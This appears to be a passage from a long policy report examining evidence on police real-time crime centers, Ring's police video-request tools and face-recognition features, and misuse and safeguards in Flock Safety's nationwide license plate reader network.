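Police in Scottsdale, Arizona, describe a similar case from 2024. Plate readers detected a stolen vehicle whose driver had stabbed two women in nearby cities. Analysts turned traffic cameras to find the vehicle, then used a shopping mall's cameras and a drone to guide officers to the driver, who was also wanted for a murder in Manhattan. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an association of police leaders, heard this account at a meeting of about 35 officials from agencies with established crime centers. The officials concluded that they had many anecdotes but that a center's effect on crime is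 hard to evaluate rigorously, according to PERF's *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026).

### What vendors and police departments claim

Marketing claims are much less cautious. In 2022 Fusus attributed a 51% reduction in crime in Jackson, Mississippi, to its platform. But in 2020, before the city launched Fusus, Jackson police had told NBC News that a 51% reduction was linked to new public cameras. Pat Fowler, a council member in Columbia, Missouri, told Context that she asked the company for data showing that its product worked and got none.

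Police departments, like vendors, can publish weak comparisons. Seattle opened its crime center in May 2025. In March 2026, the Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reported that officers were three times more likely to arrest the offender when they worked with the center's analysts. The department examined 220,000 responses to 911 calls over nine months. But analysts do not join calls at random. They help with crimes from murder to stolen cars, while many 911 calls involve no offender. If the comparison group includes those calls, the center would look effective even if it contributed nothing. PubliCola's *SPD Claims “300% Increase In Justice” Due to Surveillance Camera HQ* (2026) adds that the figures do not show how the center was involved in the arrests or whether any led to prosecution.

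The announcement also equates tripled odds with tripled likelihood. Odds are the number of cases that succeed divided by the number that fail. If officers make an arrest in 20 of 100 cases, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Tripling the odds gives 0.75, or an arrest in about 43 cases, while tripling the likelihood would give 60. The difference is small when arrests are rare, but it matters a good deal for the studies of violent crime, which mostly report odds.

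Seattle should get better evidence about what its real-time crime center achieves. The city approved the center as a two-year research project, and its inspector general hired outside evaluators led by the University of Pennsylvania's Crime and Justice Policy Lab, according to the City of Seattle's *Public Space Cameras (CCTV)*.

### Solving violent crime in Miami and Hartford

Researchers usually measure crime solving by the clearance rate, the share of cases that police close by arresting someone or, less often, by identifying the offender when an arrest is impossible. A cleared case may still end in an acquittal, so the rate is a poor measure of whether police got the right person.

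Guerette and Przeszlowski published the first such study of a crime center in 2023. They compared 648 violent crimes that Miami's center had helped investigate with a random sample of violent crimes it had not, matched by crime type and area of the city. After adjusting for differences between the cases, they found that the odds that police cleared a case were 66% higher if the center had helped. Among cleared cases, those the center had helped with were not cleared any faster.

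*The Role and Impact of the Use of Information Technologies by Police* (Przeszlowski, Guerette and Sudderth, 2023) reports that, in the same program, police cleared 39% of the assisted cases and 33% of the others. Before any adjustment, the odds of clearance were therefore about 1.3 times as high for assisted cases. An increase of 66% in the odds would raise a clearance rate of 33% to about 45%, a gain of 12 percentage points, which is large if the center caused it.

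It is hard to tell whether the center caused the higher clearance rate. The center assisted only 3% of the city's violent crime cases, and those cases were unusual. Private video turned up in 286 of them but in only 71 of the comparison cases, and police obtained 47 search warrants in the assisted cases and 12 in the comparison cases. Przeszlowski and colleagues acknowledge that a case seldom reaches the center without some digital evidence. The center may therefore have received cases with good evidence, which would have been easier to solve anyway. But the assisted crimes also involved more guns, which made clearance less likely, so comparing the raw percentages could understate the center's help.

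Statistical adjustment cannot fully settle this, because some of the differences could be results of the center's work. For example, an analyst at the center may find a picture of the suspect that detectives then use in a flyer. Adjusting for flyers would remove part of the center's effect, but not adjusting for them risks crediting the center with work that detectives would have done without it. *Criminal Justice professor works with Miami police to create real-time crime center* (FIU News, 2019) also reported that Guerette had worked with Miami police to create the center, so he was not a detached evaluator.

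The benefit varied by type of crime. Police cleared six of the assisted sexual assaults and four of those in the comparison group, a difference too small to support a conclusion in a sample of 42 cases. Sexual assaults often happen in private places that street cameras don't cover, and investigators relied on victim interviews, DNA and line-ups. Social media searches were the only crime center tool that played a noticeable part.

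*Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)* (Barao and Mastroianni, 2024) examined all 243 criminal shootings that injured or killed someone in Hartford, Connecticut, in 2022 and 2023. Police solved 105 of them. The city's center worked on 86% of the cases, so the study mostly compares what its analysts did in different cases. After adjustment for 17 other factors, the odds of solving a case were 5.4 times as high when analysts found relevant video. Before adjustment, police solved about 58% of the shootings with video and 27% of those without it. Gunshot alerts and license plate searches had no significant effect.

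The figure of 5.4 probably overstates the center's contribution. Barao and Mastroianni counted video only if it showed the shooting or something related to it, such as a suspect or a vehicle. A shooting in front of a camera would be easier to solve even if Hartford had no crime center, because a detective could ask for the recording. Detectives who already have a suspect's name also know better where to look for video. Mastroianni works for the Hartford police, but the study gives readers enough detail to judge these problems themselves.

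### Chicago's district centers

Chicago provides a stronger comparison because it opened centers in stages, in 20 of its 23 police districts between January 2017 and February 2019. Arietti (2024), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, used seven years of monthly data to compare changes in districts that had a center with changes in districts that did not yet have one. This method, difference-in-differences, cancels out fixed differences between districts and citywide trends. The study also avoids the selection problem in Miami, because it counts all crimes in a district, whether or not anyone asked the center for help.

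After a center opened, clearance rates rose in relative terms by 5% for violent crime, 12% for property crime and 11% overall. Chicago police cleared about 40% of violent crimes and 16.5% of property crimes in an average district and month, so the gain for each type was roughly two percentage points. That would mean about six more violent crimes and nine more property crimes cleared each month in an average district. Building and equipping the centers cost about $10.6 million, and running them costs another $600,000 a year.

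The estimates depend on how Arietti counted solved cases. Police closed nearly half of the cleared non-homicide violent crimes without an arrest, for reasons such as the suspect's death. Without those cases, the effects on violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant. The violent crime result also lost significance when Arietti dropped one of two overlapping measures of neighborhood conditions. With only 23 districts, a real effect of this size could fail such a test, but the result could also be noise.

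The 11% gain in overall clearance held under the stricter count. But overall crime includes drug and weapons offenses, which police often discover by catching someone committing them, so they record the crime and its solution together. Analysts who spot more of these offenses on camera would raise the clearance rate without solving any more burglaries. The estimates could also be too low, because a camera in one district may help solve a crime in another that has no center, which would shrink the measured difference between them.

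An earlier evaluation, published by Hollywood and colleagues in 2019, used the same staged openings to measure the effect on crime. Arietti reports estimated reductions of 3% to 17%, while Police1's overview gives 3% to 7%. If crime did fall, detectives would have had fewer cases each, which could explain part of the rise in clearance. According to EFF, a National Institute of Justice study of Detroit's Project Green Light found less property crime in some areas with participating cameras but no improvement in violent crime or its clearance.

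### Does the benefit come from joining the systems?

None of these studies separates the effect of joining systems from the effect of having them. A city that opens a crime center usually makes other changes too. It may hire analysts, install more cameras and start regular meetings between officers and detectives, and any of these could help solve crimes.

Studies of single tools show roughly what each does on its own. Arietti's review cites a study in which license plate readers improved the clearance of car thefts and robberies, though the researchers noted that the gains might depend on other technology and policies. Evidence on cameras is mixed, with modest gains mainly for theft and other property crime. Piza compared matched shootings inside and outside the area covered by gunshot detectors in Kansas City and found no significant effect on evidence collection or clearance. Studies in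 Milwaukee and Phoenix found higher clearance rates after police created units that combine gunshot alerts with ballistic evidence and gun tracing. Combining the tools may have helped, but the units also brought staff and new procedures.

Chicago comes close to a test of what joining systems adds, since its centers drew largely on technology the city already had. Arietti's model also accounted for the number of cameras and the presence of gunshot detectors in each district, so the estimated gain is in addition to the effect of those tools. But each center also added a crime analyst, a supervisor, two officers and daily briefings. The study does not show how much of the gain would have followed from hiring the same people and letting them log in to each system separately.

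In Tallahassee, a crime center joined systems that belonged to different agencies. The Leon County sheriff had run the center since 2018, and in early 2023 it became a joint center with the city and university police. Until then, the agencies had kept separate records, camera systems and investigative databases. Stults and colleagues compared monthly trends before and after the change. The recovery rate for stolen vehicles stopped declining and improved, car theft went from rising to falling, and arrests on warrants increased. Crimes against persons hardly changed. This pattern makes sense because plate readers and shared databases are most useful for finding cars and people whom police have already identified.

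The study has no comparison county, so a fall in car theft that was also happening elsewhere would look like an effect of the center. The same grant also paid for more plate readers. Stults and colleagues examined those separately and found no clear immediate reduction in car theft after installation, and more favorable results only later. By 2025 analysts were reviewing almost twice as many plate reader alerts as the sheriff's center had in 2022. That increase could come from the new readers, the new partners or both.

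In Hartford, video helped and the other tools did not, but the analysis could have hidden a benefit of joining them. An analyst may use a gunshot alert to decide which camera to check and when. If police then solve the case using the video, a model that includes both tools attributes the success to the video, although the analyst might have missed the footage without the alert.

A direct test would keep the cameras, readers and analysts the same and change only whether the analysts can search everything together. A city about to introduce a platform could choose by lottery which districts get it first, while analysts in the others keep using separate systems. Police could also record which systems an analyst needed to produce each lead. The National Policing Institute's *Smart Policing Initiative Evaluation of Indianapolis Metropolitan Police Department’s Real-Time Crime Center* could provide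 a partial test because it concerns improvements to an existing center, although the effects of several changes made at once would again be difficult to separate.

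## How did home doorbell cameras become a police source?

A crime center's live feeds come mostly from businesses and public agencies. Police usually get household video by asking for it. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, has built, removed and rebuilt the tools police use to make those requests.

### From private emails to public posts

Ring launched Neighbors in 2017 as an app where residents could share news of crimes, emergencies and lost pets, and police could join too. In *Building Better Communities Together* (2019), Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, presented it as a way for police to get residents' help with investigations while Ring protected its customers' privacy. Police asked for help by bulk email. EFF reported that one request could go to Ring customers across an area of up to half a square mile. According to a Ring fact sheet, police could not see how many people had received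 a request or who had declined.

The public also could not see what police were asking for. According to PBS, one request came to light later, when EFF reported that Los Angeles police had asked for Ring footage of Black Lives Matter protests in 2020.

By 2021, police departments in all but two states could email Ring owners to request footage, according to TechRadar's *Ring removes the most controversial feature from its Neighbors app*. That June, Ring ended the emails and required police to publish each request in the Neighbors app's feed as a "Request for Assistance" post. EFF thought the change might also mean police reached fewer owners, since only some Ring customers used Neighbors.

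### Video without the owner's consent

Owners could ignore these requests, but Ring also had their video on its servers. In July 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that Ring had given police footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent. Fox Business' *Amazon's Ring dinged for handing over footage to law enforcement* quotes the letter, in which Amazon said each case involved imminent danger of death or serious injury. Police describe the emergency on a form, and Ring decides whether to release the video. EFF objected that this lets police and a company decide between themselves, without a warrant.

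The eleven disclosures in six months were all made in emergencies, and the figure excludes video that police obtained with warrants. Eleven is a small number for a service that had enrolled 2,161 police agencies, and a kidnapping is a good reason to act quickly. But Senator Markey's office (2022) reported that Ring's police partnerships had increased more than fivefold since November 2019.

In 2023 Ring paid $5.8 million to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to OODA Loop. The allegations were about Ring employees' access to customers' videos. The case did not concern police, but it involved the same weakness, which is that once a clip is on a company's server, people the owner never chose may be able to see it.

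In January 2024, Ring shut down Requests for Assistance, which had given police a convenient way to collect video. GeekWire noted that Eric Kuhn, the executive who announced this in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post* (2024), gave no reason. Police could still get footage without a warrant if they could show an emergency. They could also still post a plea for footage, and owners could still send it to them directly, according to the ABA Journal, so a Bloomberg report repeated by GeekWire was too strong in saying that police would now need a warrant in all other cases.

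### Community Requests

Ring began offering police a tool called Community Requests in September 2025. Siminoff had said in *Ring announces plans to work with Axon* (2025) that requests would start in Axon's software, where many departments already store their evidence. An officer draws the area on a map, sets a time window, describes the incident, and adds contact details and an investigation code. Moderators check the request, and Ring posts it in Neighbors and notifies its customers in the area.

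Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests* says owners have 60 days to respond to a request. They can search their own recordings by typing a phrase such as "blue sedan" and choose which clips to send. The clips go straight to Axon's storage service, Axon Evidence. Only local police and fire departments can make requests, and only for their own investigations. Ring's *Community Request*, a guide for those agencies, bars requests about vague suspicious activity. It also requires any description of a suspect by race, height, age and sex to include two distinctive features, such as clothing or a vehicle. Police do not learn who ignored a request or how many Ring cameras the area has.

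When owners do share a video, Ring automatically sends the investigator their home address and account email address too, and they cannot withdraw the video later. Ring's rule limits who may ask for a video, but the agency that made the request then controls access to it and decides under its own rules who may watch it.

### What the Flock link would have done

On October 16, 2025, Ring and Flock Safety announced that police would also be able to make Community Requests from FlockOS and Flock Nova, two Flock platforms for investigators. According to Ring (2025) and the companies' joint press release (Flock Safety, 2025), an officer would enter the location and time of the incident, an investigation code and details of what police were investigating. Flock's software would send the request to Ring, which would post it publicly in Neighbors and notify customers, as it did for Axon's users.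 If a customer chose to share video, Flock would deliver the clips to the requesting agency through FlockOS or Flock Nova.

The plan would have given the tool to more police, since Flock counted 5,000 law enforcement agencies among its customers. It would also have put the chosen clips into software from Flock, which runs many of those agencies' plate readers. An officer could then have more easily found where plate readers had recorded a car seen in a doorbell video. The plan would not have let officers watch Ring cameras live or search the footage stored on Ring's servers.

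Flock Safety (2025) promised owners in a blog post on the partnership that their personal information would stay private. But Ring said the process would not change for its customers, and with Axon that process includes sending police the owner's home address.

### Search Party and the Super Bowl

Ring had meanwhile added a feature called Search Party to cameras already on people's houses. When someone reports a lost dog in the Ring app, participating outdoor cameras nearby automatically look for a dog that resembles it. Amazon stresses that owners decide whether to share video of a possible match, but by then their cameras have already done the search. Search Party was on by default when Ring announced it in autumn 2025, according to Briefly's *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default*, so an owner who never opened the settings could take part without knowing it.

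In February 2026 Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, which nearly 125 million people watched. The 30-second commercial showed cameras throughout a neighborhood finding a family's lost dog. 404 Media described how software drew a box around the dog and labeled it "Milo Match". Many viewers took the ad as a preview of software that tracks people. Solove (2026), in *Three TV Commercials Show What's Wrong with Big Tech, Privacy, and AI*, asked why cameras that can track down dogs could not do the same to humans. According to Janjevic (2026), in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*, a Ring spokesperson said that Search Party could not process human biometrics and that she knew of no plans for such a feature "at this point".

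On February 12, four days after the game, Ring and Flock canceled their planned link. Ring (2026) explained that the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". It said that the companies made the decision jointly and that no customer video ever went to Flock, because the link never launched. Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026) confirms this but gives no other reason.

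Given the timing, the outcry very likely played a part, though neither company said it did. The Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. The link with Flock, which the commercial had not mentioned, ended amid the backlash, but Ring kept Search Party and around the same time opened it to Americans who don't own a Ring camera.

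Community Requests stayed too. In a version of its statement in Police1's *Ring cancels planned Flock Safety integration*, Ring promised to continue with current partners, and it still requires police to have an Axon Evidence account. Axon also sells license plate readers, so a department can still get doorbell clips and plate reads from one company. Cox (2026), in *Is Your City Using Axon License Plate Cameras?*, was filing public records requests in September to find out how police use the readers.

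Ring has continued to expand since the cancellation. Police in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, joined Neighbors in August 2026 (Raflik, 2026, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform*). In September, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the app and Search Party would reach the United Kingdom in October.

### Familiar Faces

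Familiar Faces, which Ring launched in the United States in December 2025, recognizes people at the door. If an owner turns it on, the camera can send the alert "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". Like Search Party, it does not require a new camera. When EFF asked whether it would work on old ones, Ring (2025) answered that it would be available across its 2K and 4K devices.

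The software has to turn the face of everyone who comes close enough into a set of numbers before it can tell whether that person is a stranger. Ring told EFF that it does this processing in the cloud, does not use the data to train its software, and deletes an unnamed person's profile if the camera does not see that person again within the owner's video storage period, which is 30 to 180 days. Under that rule, a letter carrier who comes every day would stay in the system indefinitely, even if the owner never named them.

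EFF also asked whether Ring could list every camera that had detected a particular face if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Ring answered with a single "No". If that is accurate, each owner's collection of faces is separate, and police cannot use Familiar Faces to follow someone from porch to porch. But the matching runs on Amazon's servers, so the company could probably change this without replacing any cameras. EFF's main worry is that Ring could combine face recognition with the neighborhood search it already runs for dogs. There is no evidence that Ring is doing so.

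### Ring's case and the critics'

Police already went door to door asking for video, and Ring (2025) argues that Community Requests improves on this because an online request is faster and leaves a full record. The point about the record is fair, since anyone can look up a Community Request in Neighbors, while a doorstep conversation leaves no public record. Ring also stresses that sharing is voluntary.

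Ring's best example is the shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Police in Providence, Rhode Island, posted a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbors had sent 168 videos. By Ring's account, one of the videos revealed a new key witness, which helped police identify the suspect's vehicle and solve the case. Ring told this story in the same statement that announced the cancellation of the Flock link. Officers knocking on doors might also have found the video, but with a gunman at large, getting it sooner was valuable. The request also worked without the Flock link.

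Critics doubt that the limits will last. WBUR (2025) reported that data experts were concerned about the Axon partnership because of Ring's past work with police. Ring's current rules are company policy, which it can change again. It ended bulk emails in 2021 and Requests for Assistance in 2024, then launched a replacement in 2025. Online requests also take less of the officers' time, which used to limit how often police asked.

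### What the owner's consent covers

Ring camera owners have a real choice when answering a Community Request. They know what police are investigating, pick which clips to share, and can refuse without police finding out. Unless there is a warrant or an emergency, refusing also keeps the video from police.

The people in the video have no such choice. EFF asked Ring whether it would seek consent from anyone besides camera owners for Familiar Faces. Ring pointed to a message in the app reminding customers to obey laws that may require consent. Owners can't realistically ask everyone who comes to the door. The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com* (Feldman, Hecht and colleagues, 2026), a proposed class action, alleges millions of people had their faces scanned without agreeing to it. It also alleges Ring does not offer the feature in Texas, Illinois or Portland, Oregon, which have strict biometric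 laws.

In September Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that broader state laws cannot support biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorize, according to Kimery's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (2026). The first argument puts passers-by in a weak position, because someone who received no notice has little way of knowing which doorbells had the feature turned on. Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022) reports that in an earlier suit over faces recorded by Ring cameras, a federal judge in Seattle let the claims proceed because the court could not yet tell whether Ring could identify particular people.

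Police may later combine a doorbell video with other records, and neither the owner nor the passer-by has agreed to that. Suppose a resident shares a clip to help catch a package thief, and it also shows a neighbor's visitor getting out of a car. The plate and the face are both linking keys. An officer could search for the plate in plate reader records, and for the face in face recognition software if the department has it. Ring tells owners that they cannot take a clip back, but its instructions do not mention searches like these. Canceling the Flock link did not prevent them, because an officer can still read the plate in one program and type it into another.

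## What happens when thousands of agencies can search each other's cameras?

An officer who reads a plate in a doorbell clip can look for the car far outside the neighborhood, because Flock Safety lets police departments search one another's license plate readers. Some 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the system. By August 2026 the company had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and they recorded 20 billion plate scans a month. These figures come from a Washington Post investigation, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). *Partners in Surveillance*, an early article about the network, reported up to 500 million scans a month, so the volume has grown about 40-fold.

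### How a town joins

Each Flock Safety customer has an administrator who decides which other agencies may search its cameras. *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, lists the options. A department can keep its data to itself, share it with individual departments, or share it with every agency within a chosen distance or its state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets police search for one complete plate number across the cameras of every department that has joined. Langley says Flock built National Lookup for cases involving missing persons and far-reaching crimes such as trafficking.

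National Lookup is generally understood to be reciprocal, according to *Sharing is Caring?*, an article on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs. A department that wants to search other towns' cameras therefore opens its own. Suppose a town bought plate readers to catch car thieves. Its detectives have a good reason to join, because thieves drive stolen cars out of town, but joining also makes the town's readers part of a national tracking tool. A deputy a thousand miles away can then type in a plate, give a reason, and see when and where the town's readers photographed that car. The search covers whatever records each camera owner still stores, which is up to 30 days' worth under Flock's usual retention period. The council that voted for the readers may never have discussed joining National Lookup.

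Some towns shared more than they had agreed to. *Documented Misuse*, an activist timeline, reports that federal agencies used a camera in Mountain View, California, without consent between August and November 2024, because the National Lookup setting was on without the city knowing. According to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a resident's records request in Pflugerville, Texas, revealed in August 2026 that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data, and the city covered its cameras. The institute is a law firm that campaigns against plate readers and represents the two drivers suing Norfolk. Norfolk, by contrast, deliberately shared its plate reads with hundreds of agencies. According to Soyfer and Frommer, the city was "happy to allow sharing to anyone who would like it."

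Who can see an agency's plate data can depend on its contract with Flock as well as its settings. The ACLU found that Flock's default agreement gives the company a license to share the data. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Boston police asked for changes to the agreement. Flock's CEO, Garrett Langley, has since promised a plain-English explanation of the contract and maintains that customers own the data and decide who sees it.

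The network is useful because kidnappers and car thieves cross city limits. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) describes how police in Taylor, Michigan, worked with federal agents and used Flock's readers to break up a child sex trafficking ring, with seven arrests. He also credits the system with detecting more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026. He does not separate the cases that needed another town's cameras from those a department could have solved with its own.

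### Immigration, abortion and protest

According to *Documented Misuse*, 404 Media reported in May 2025 that local police had run more than 4,000 searches on behalf of others and listed them under immigration enforcement. In such searches, a federal agent needs no Flock account, because a local officer enters the plate. Some federal agents also had more direct access through a pilot program that Flock admitted running with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations (Institute for Justice, 2025). That August, in Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Langley announced that Flock would put federal users in a separate category and stop adding them to statewide or nationwide lookup. By March 2026, a spokesperson had told Gioino that Flock had no contracts with the federal agencies in question and that they therefore could not access the data directly.

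Langley replies more broadly that helping federal agents is a local decision, legal in some states and illegal in others. He is right about the law, but a town can decide only for its own officers. If it forbids them to help with immigration enforcement but shares its cameras widely, an officer from a town that allows such help can still use those cameras for immigration enforcement.

In 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had reportedly ended a pregnancy with medication. Flock and the Institute for Justice disagree about why. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, relying on the sheriff, wrote that her family feared she was hurt and asked for help, that deputies treated her as a missing person and never as a suspect, and that she turned up safe in Dallas a couple of days later. The institute says the deputy was acting at the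 request of her abusive partner. Both agree that the search covered cameras across the country, including in states where abortion is legal. The towns that owned the cameras had no say in the search.

After the Texas search, Flock audited all searches on its system and found no credible case of police using it to locate women seeking healthcare. But such an audit depends on what officers typed. In January 2026, Wisconsin prosecutors charged an officer who, according to an affidavit, had used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to the complaint, he admitted searching for her car and labeling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

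The evidence on protests is thinner. One Norfolk officer repeatedly gave "protestor identification" as the reason for a search, and Soyfer and Frommer write that nobody asked why. The stated reason doesn't show whether the protesters were suspected of a crime. Common Dreams lists spying on protesters among the abuses in the Institute for Justice's database. Surveillance can also reach people on different political sides. ACLU (2026) reports that a federal agency used plate readers to identify people at a gun show.

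### Officers who track people they know

The best-documented misuse is by officers who search for personal reasons. By August 2026, the Washington Post had counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

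In one of these cases, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times over roughly 13 months. He texted his former girlfriend about where she had been, and she paid a mechanic to look for a tracker on her car. He later told her that he had used Flock, but claimed it was a lapse he wouldn't repeat. She learned how many searches he had run only when she looked up her plate on Have I Been Flocked. He was charged with stalking and misuse of plate readers but died before trial.

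In September 2026, San Jose police disclosed that an officer had searched plate reader data for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, then told the cousin where she had been (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). The department fired him, but he faced no criminal charge, partly because California's laws against unauthorized searches do not cover plate reader data. At least eight states, including Georgia, have made misuse of plate readers a crime.

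David Ulevitch, a partner at an investment firm that backs Flock, told the Post that the number of cases was "infinitesimally small". Fifty officers among Flock's 140,000 active users is about 1 in 2,800. But the fifty are only the officers who were caught, and some officers have avoided detection for a long time. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. A deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, and the sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about it. The Institute for Justice's list had reached 197 incidents by autumn, but it also includes wrongful stops and officers who looked up their own cars, so it isn't directly comparable with the Post's count.

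### Do the logs work as a check?

Langley told the Post that misuse is inevitable and that Flock's job is to make sure officers know they will be held accountable. Flock permanently saves every search and its stated reason in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered. These logs have led to firings. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six police employees, four of them officers, in August 2026 after Flock's voluntary audit function revealed the misuse. Albany, Georgia, fired five officers the month before.

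Search logs are only useful if somebody reads them. In Norfolk, no official looked at the audit files for more than two years, until May 2025, according to Soyfer and Frommer's brief, which relies on the city's own records and testimony. By then officers had run over 230,000 searches. The three most common reasons they entered, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly 75,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la". The department has found two cases of misuse, neither through an audit. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group obtained the police logs and found that 85% of searches had a one-word justification and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

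Even a diligent supervisor who checks entries one at a time could miss a stalker. Norfolk's officers ran about 9,000 searches a month. The Braselton chief averaged 46 a month on his former girlfriend and her daughter. If a Norfolk officer did the same and a supervisor checked 100 random searches each month, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of the 46, and an entry it did include might be labeled "investigation", like many others. Sorting the log by plate works much better, because a private car with 46 searches in a month stands out. The reviewer still has to be someone other than the culprit. In Braselton the culprit ran the department. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective with misconduct after a separate inquiry found that he had misused Flock while he was investigating another officer's misuse of it.

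Towns have even more trouble checking searches by outsiders. Other agencies commonly search a single city's data hundreds of thousands of times a month. Reading 200,000 entries at ten seconds each would take about 556 hours a month, or more than three full-time jobs, and the town may have only a few cameras. In January 2026 Flock also removed the most useful details from these network logs: the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description and the typed reason. According to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, the company said this would protect investigations and officers. Both concerns are legitimate, because a public log can warn a suspect. But a town can no longer tell from its network log which officer searched its cameras or whom he was looking for. A woman like the chief's former girlfriend has also lost one of the few ways to find out that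 an officer is tracking her.

### What Flock changed

On August 13, 2026, about a week after the Post's investigation, Flock announced new safeguards. The most promising is a wider rollout of Audit Assistance, a feature introduced in April that looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. More than a third of customers had already turned it on, and Flock will require all its police customers to use it by the end of the year. If a user's activity meets the criteria for abnormal behavior, Flock will suspend the user's access until an administrator reviews the activity.

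By the same deadline, officers will have to enter a case code for each search, except in emergencies, when an administrator must review the search. A code makes lying harder only if somebody checks it. Norfolk has had to collect case or call numbers since July 2025, and an official testified that nobody verifies them because it would take too long. Langley did not say in his announcement whether Flock will check that a code belongs to a real case.

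Cities will also be able to choose which offenses outsiders may search their cameras for. A city could allow searches for stolen cars and block those related to immigration. This addresses the problem of towns with opposite policies, but it relies on the searching officer to name the offense truthfully.

Flock also cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. Langley wrote that more than 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week, and detectives will be able to preserve particular records for longer as evidence. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) points out that the new default is optional. Existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change, so the announcement alone did not cause any records to be deleted.

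Rankin and Lauer reported that the ACLU, in a blog post, said shorter retention could be a step in the right direction but called the other changes "retreads". Robert Frommer, one of the Norfolk drivers' lawyers, objected that police officers would still decide whom to search for, a decision he said judges should make. Whether the Constitution requires judges to decide is a question for the courts. A former police commander told the Post that waiting for a warrant could delay the response to an active threat, and Flock has said it is not in a position to require warrants.

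### Limits on sharing

California bars police from sharing plate data across state lines, but data can still be shared illegally without any officer deciding to share it. Flock told Santa Cruz that the design of its system had unintentionally let agencies outside California search the city's data, in breach of state law. The council ended the contract, and the city's eight readers are no longer in use.

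Flock disabled National Lookup for California agencies in March 2025 and blocked new sharing relationships with outside agencies in June, according to the company's *Does Flock Share Data with ICE*. In a later notice to California customers, the company said that nobody could set up out-of-state or federal sharing any longer, even by mistake. Flock also blocks any search whose typed reason contains words related to immigration or reproductive healthcare.

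van Pelt, in *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, doubts that the bans are working. He found that one-to-one searches have increased as states tightened their laws and suspects that police are using them to rebuild a national network. The logs can support the first point more firmly than the second. Have I Been Flocked, which published his article, has already withdrawn its own reports on out-of-state searches in California because its method of detecting them proved unreliable.

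The evidence from Illinois is clearer because Flock itself admitted the violations. A state law that took effect in 2024 prohibits outside agencies from searching Illinois cameras for immigration offenses, abortion or gender-affirming care. Flock required outside officers to attest that they would comply, but later found that some agencies had searched Illinois data anyway and typed prohibited reasons. In June 2025 it added the word filter it now uses in California. The filter blocks searches when officers type a prohibited reason, but not when they type "investigation", as many do for ordinary searches.

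Virginia went further in July 2025. Its law cut retention to 21 days, limited searches to listed purposes and required a case or call number. Flock ended all out-of-state sharing for Virginia agencies and blocked federal agencies from requesting access, but agencies within the state can still share with one another. Several signs suggest weak compliance. Norfolk does not apply the 21-day limit to data that officers download, and its officials disagreed under oath about whether officers could search for purposes the law does not list. In Henrico County, fire marshals had access to Flock in violation of the law until an internal review ended it in August 2026, more than a year after the law took effect.

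### Limits on keeping the records

An executive order by Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, took effect on September 30, 2026. It requires officers to state a legitimate purpose for each search, and it requires agencies to audit searches every month and delete records within 30 days unless they are needed for an active investigation. Flock's default was already 30 days, so the order shortens retention only for agencies that had chosen a longer period. The monthly audit is the larger change, but it is too early to know whether departments are doing it. Kehoe has asked lawmakers to turn the rules into law and add serious penalties.

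A bill under discussion in Wyoming would allow license plate readers to record only the plate and would require deletion within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. New Hampshire already has a three-minute rule, according to Breached.company (2026). Under such a rule, police can still receive an alert when a stolen car passes, but neither they nor anyone else on the network can look up where a car was last week, because the records no longer exist. This makes a short retention period easier to enforce than a limit on sharing, which depends on settings, filters and what officers type.

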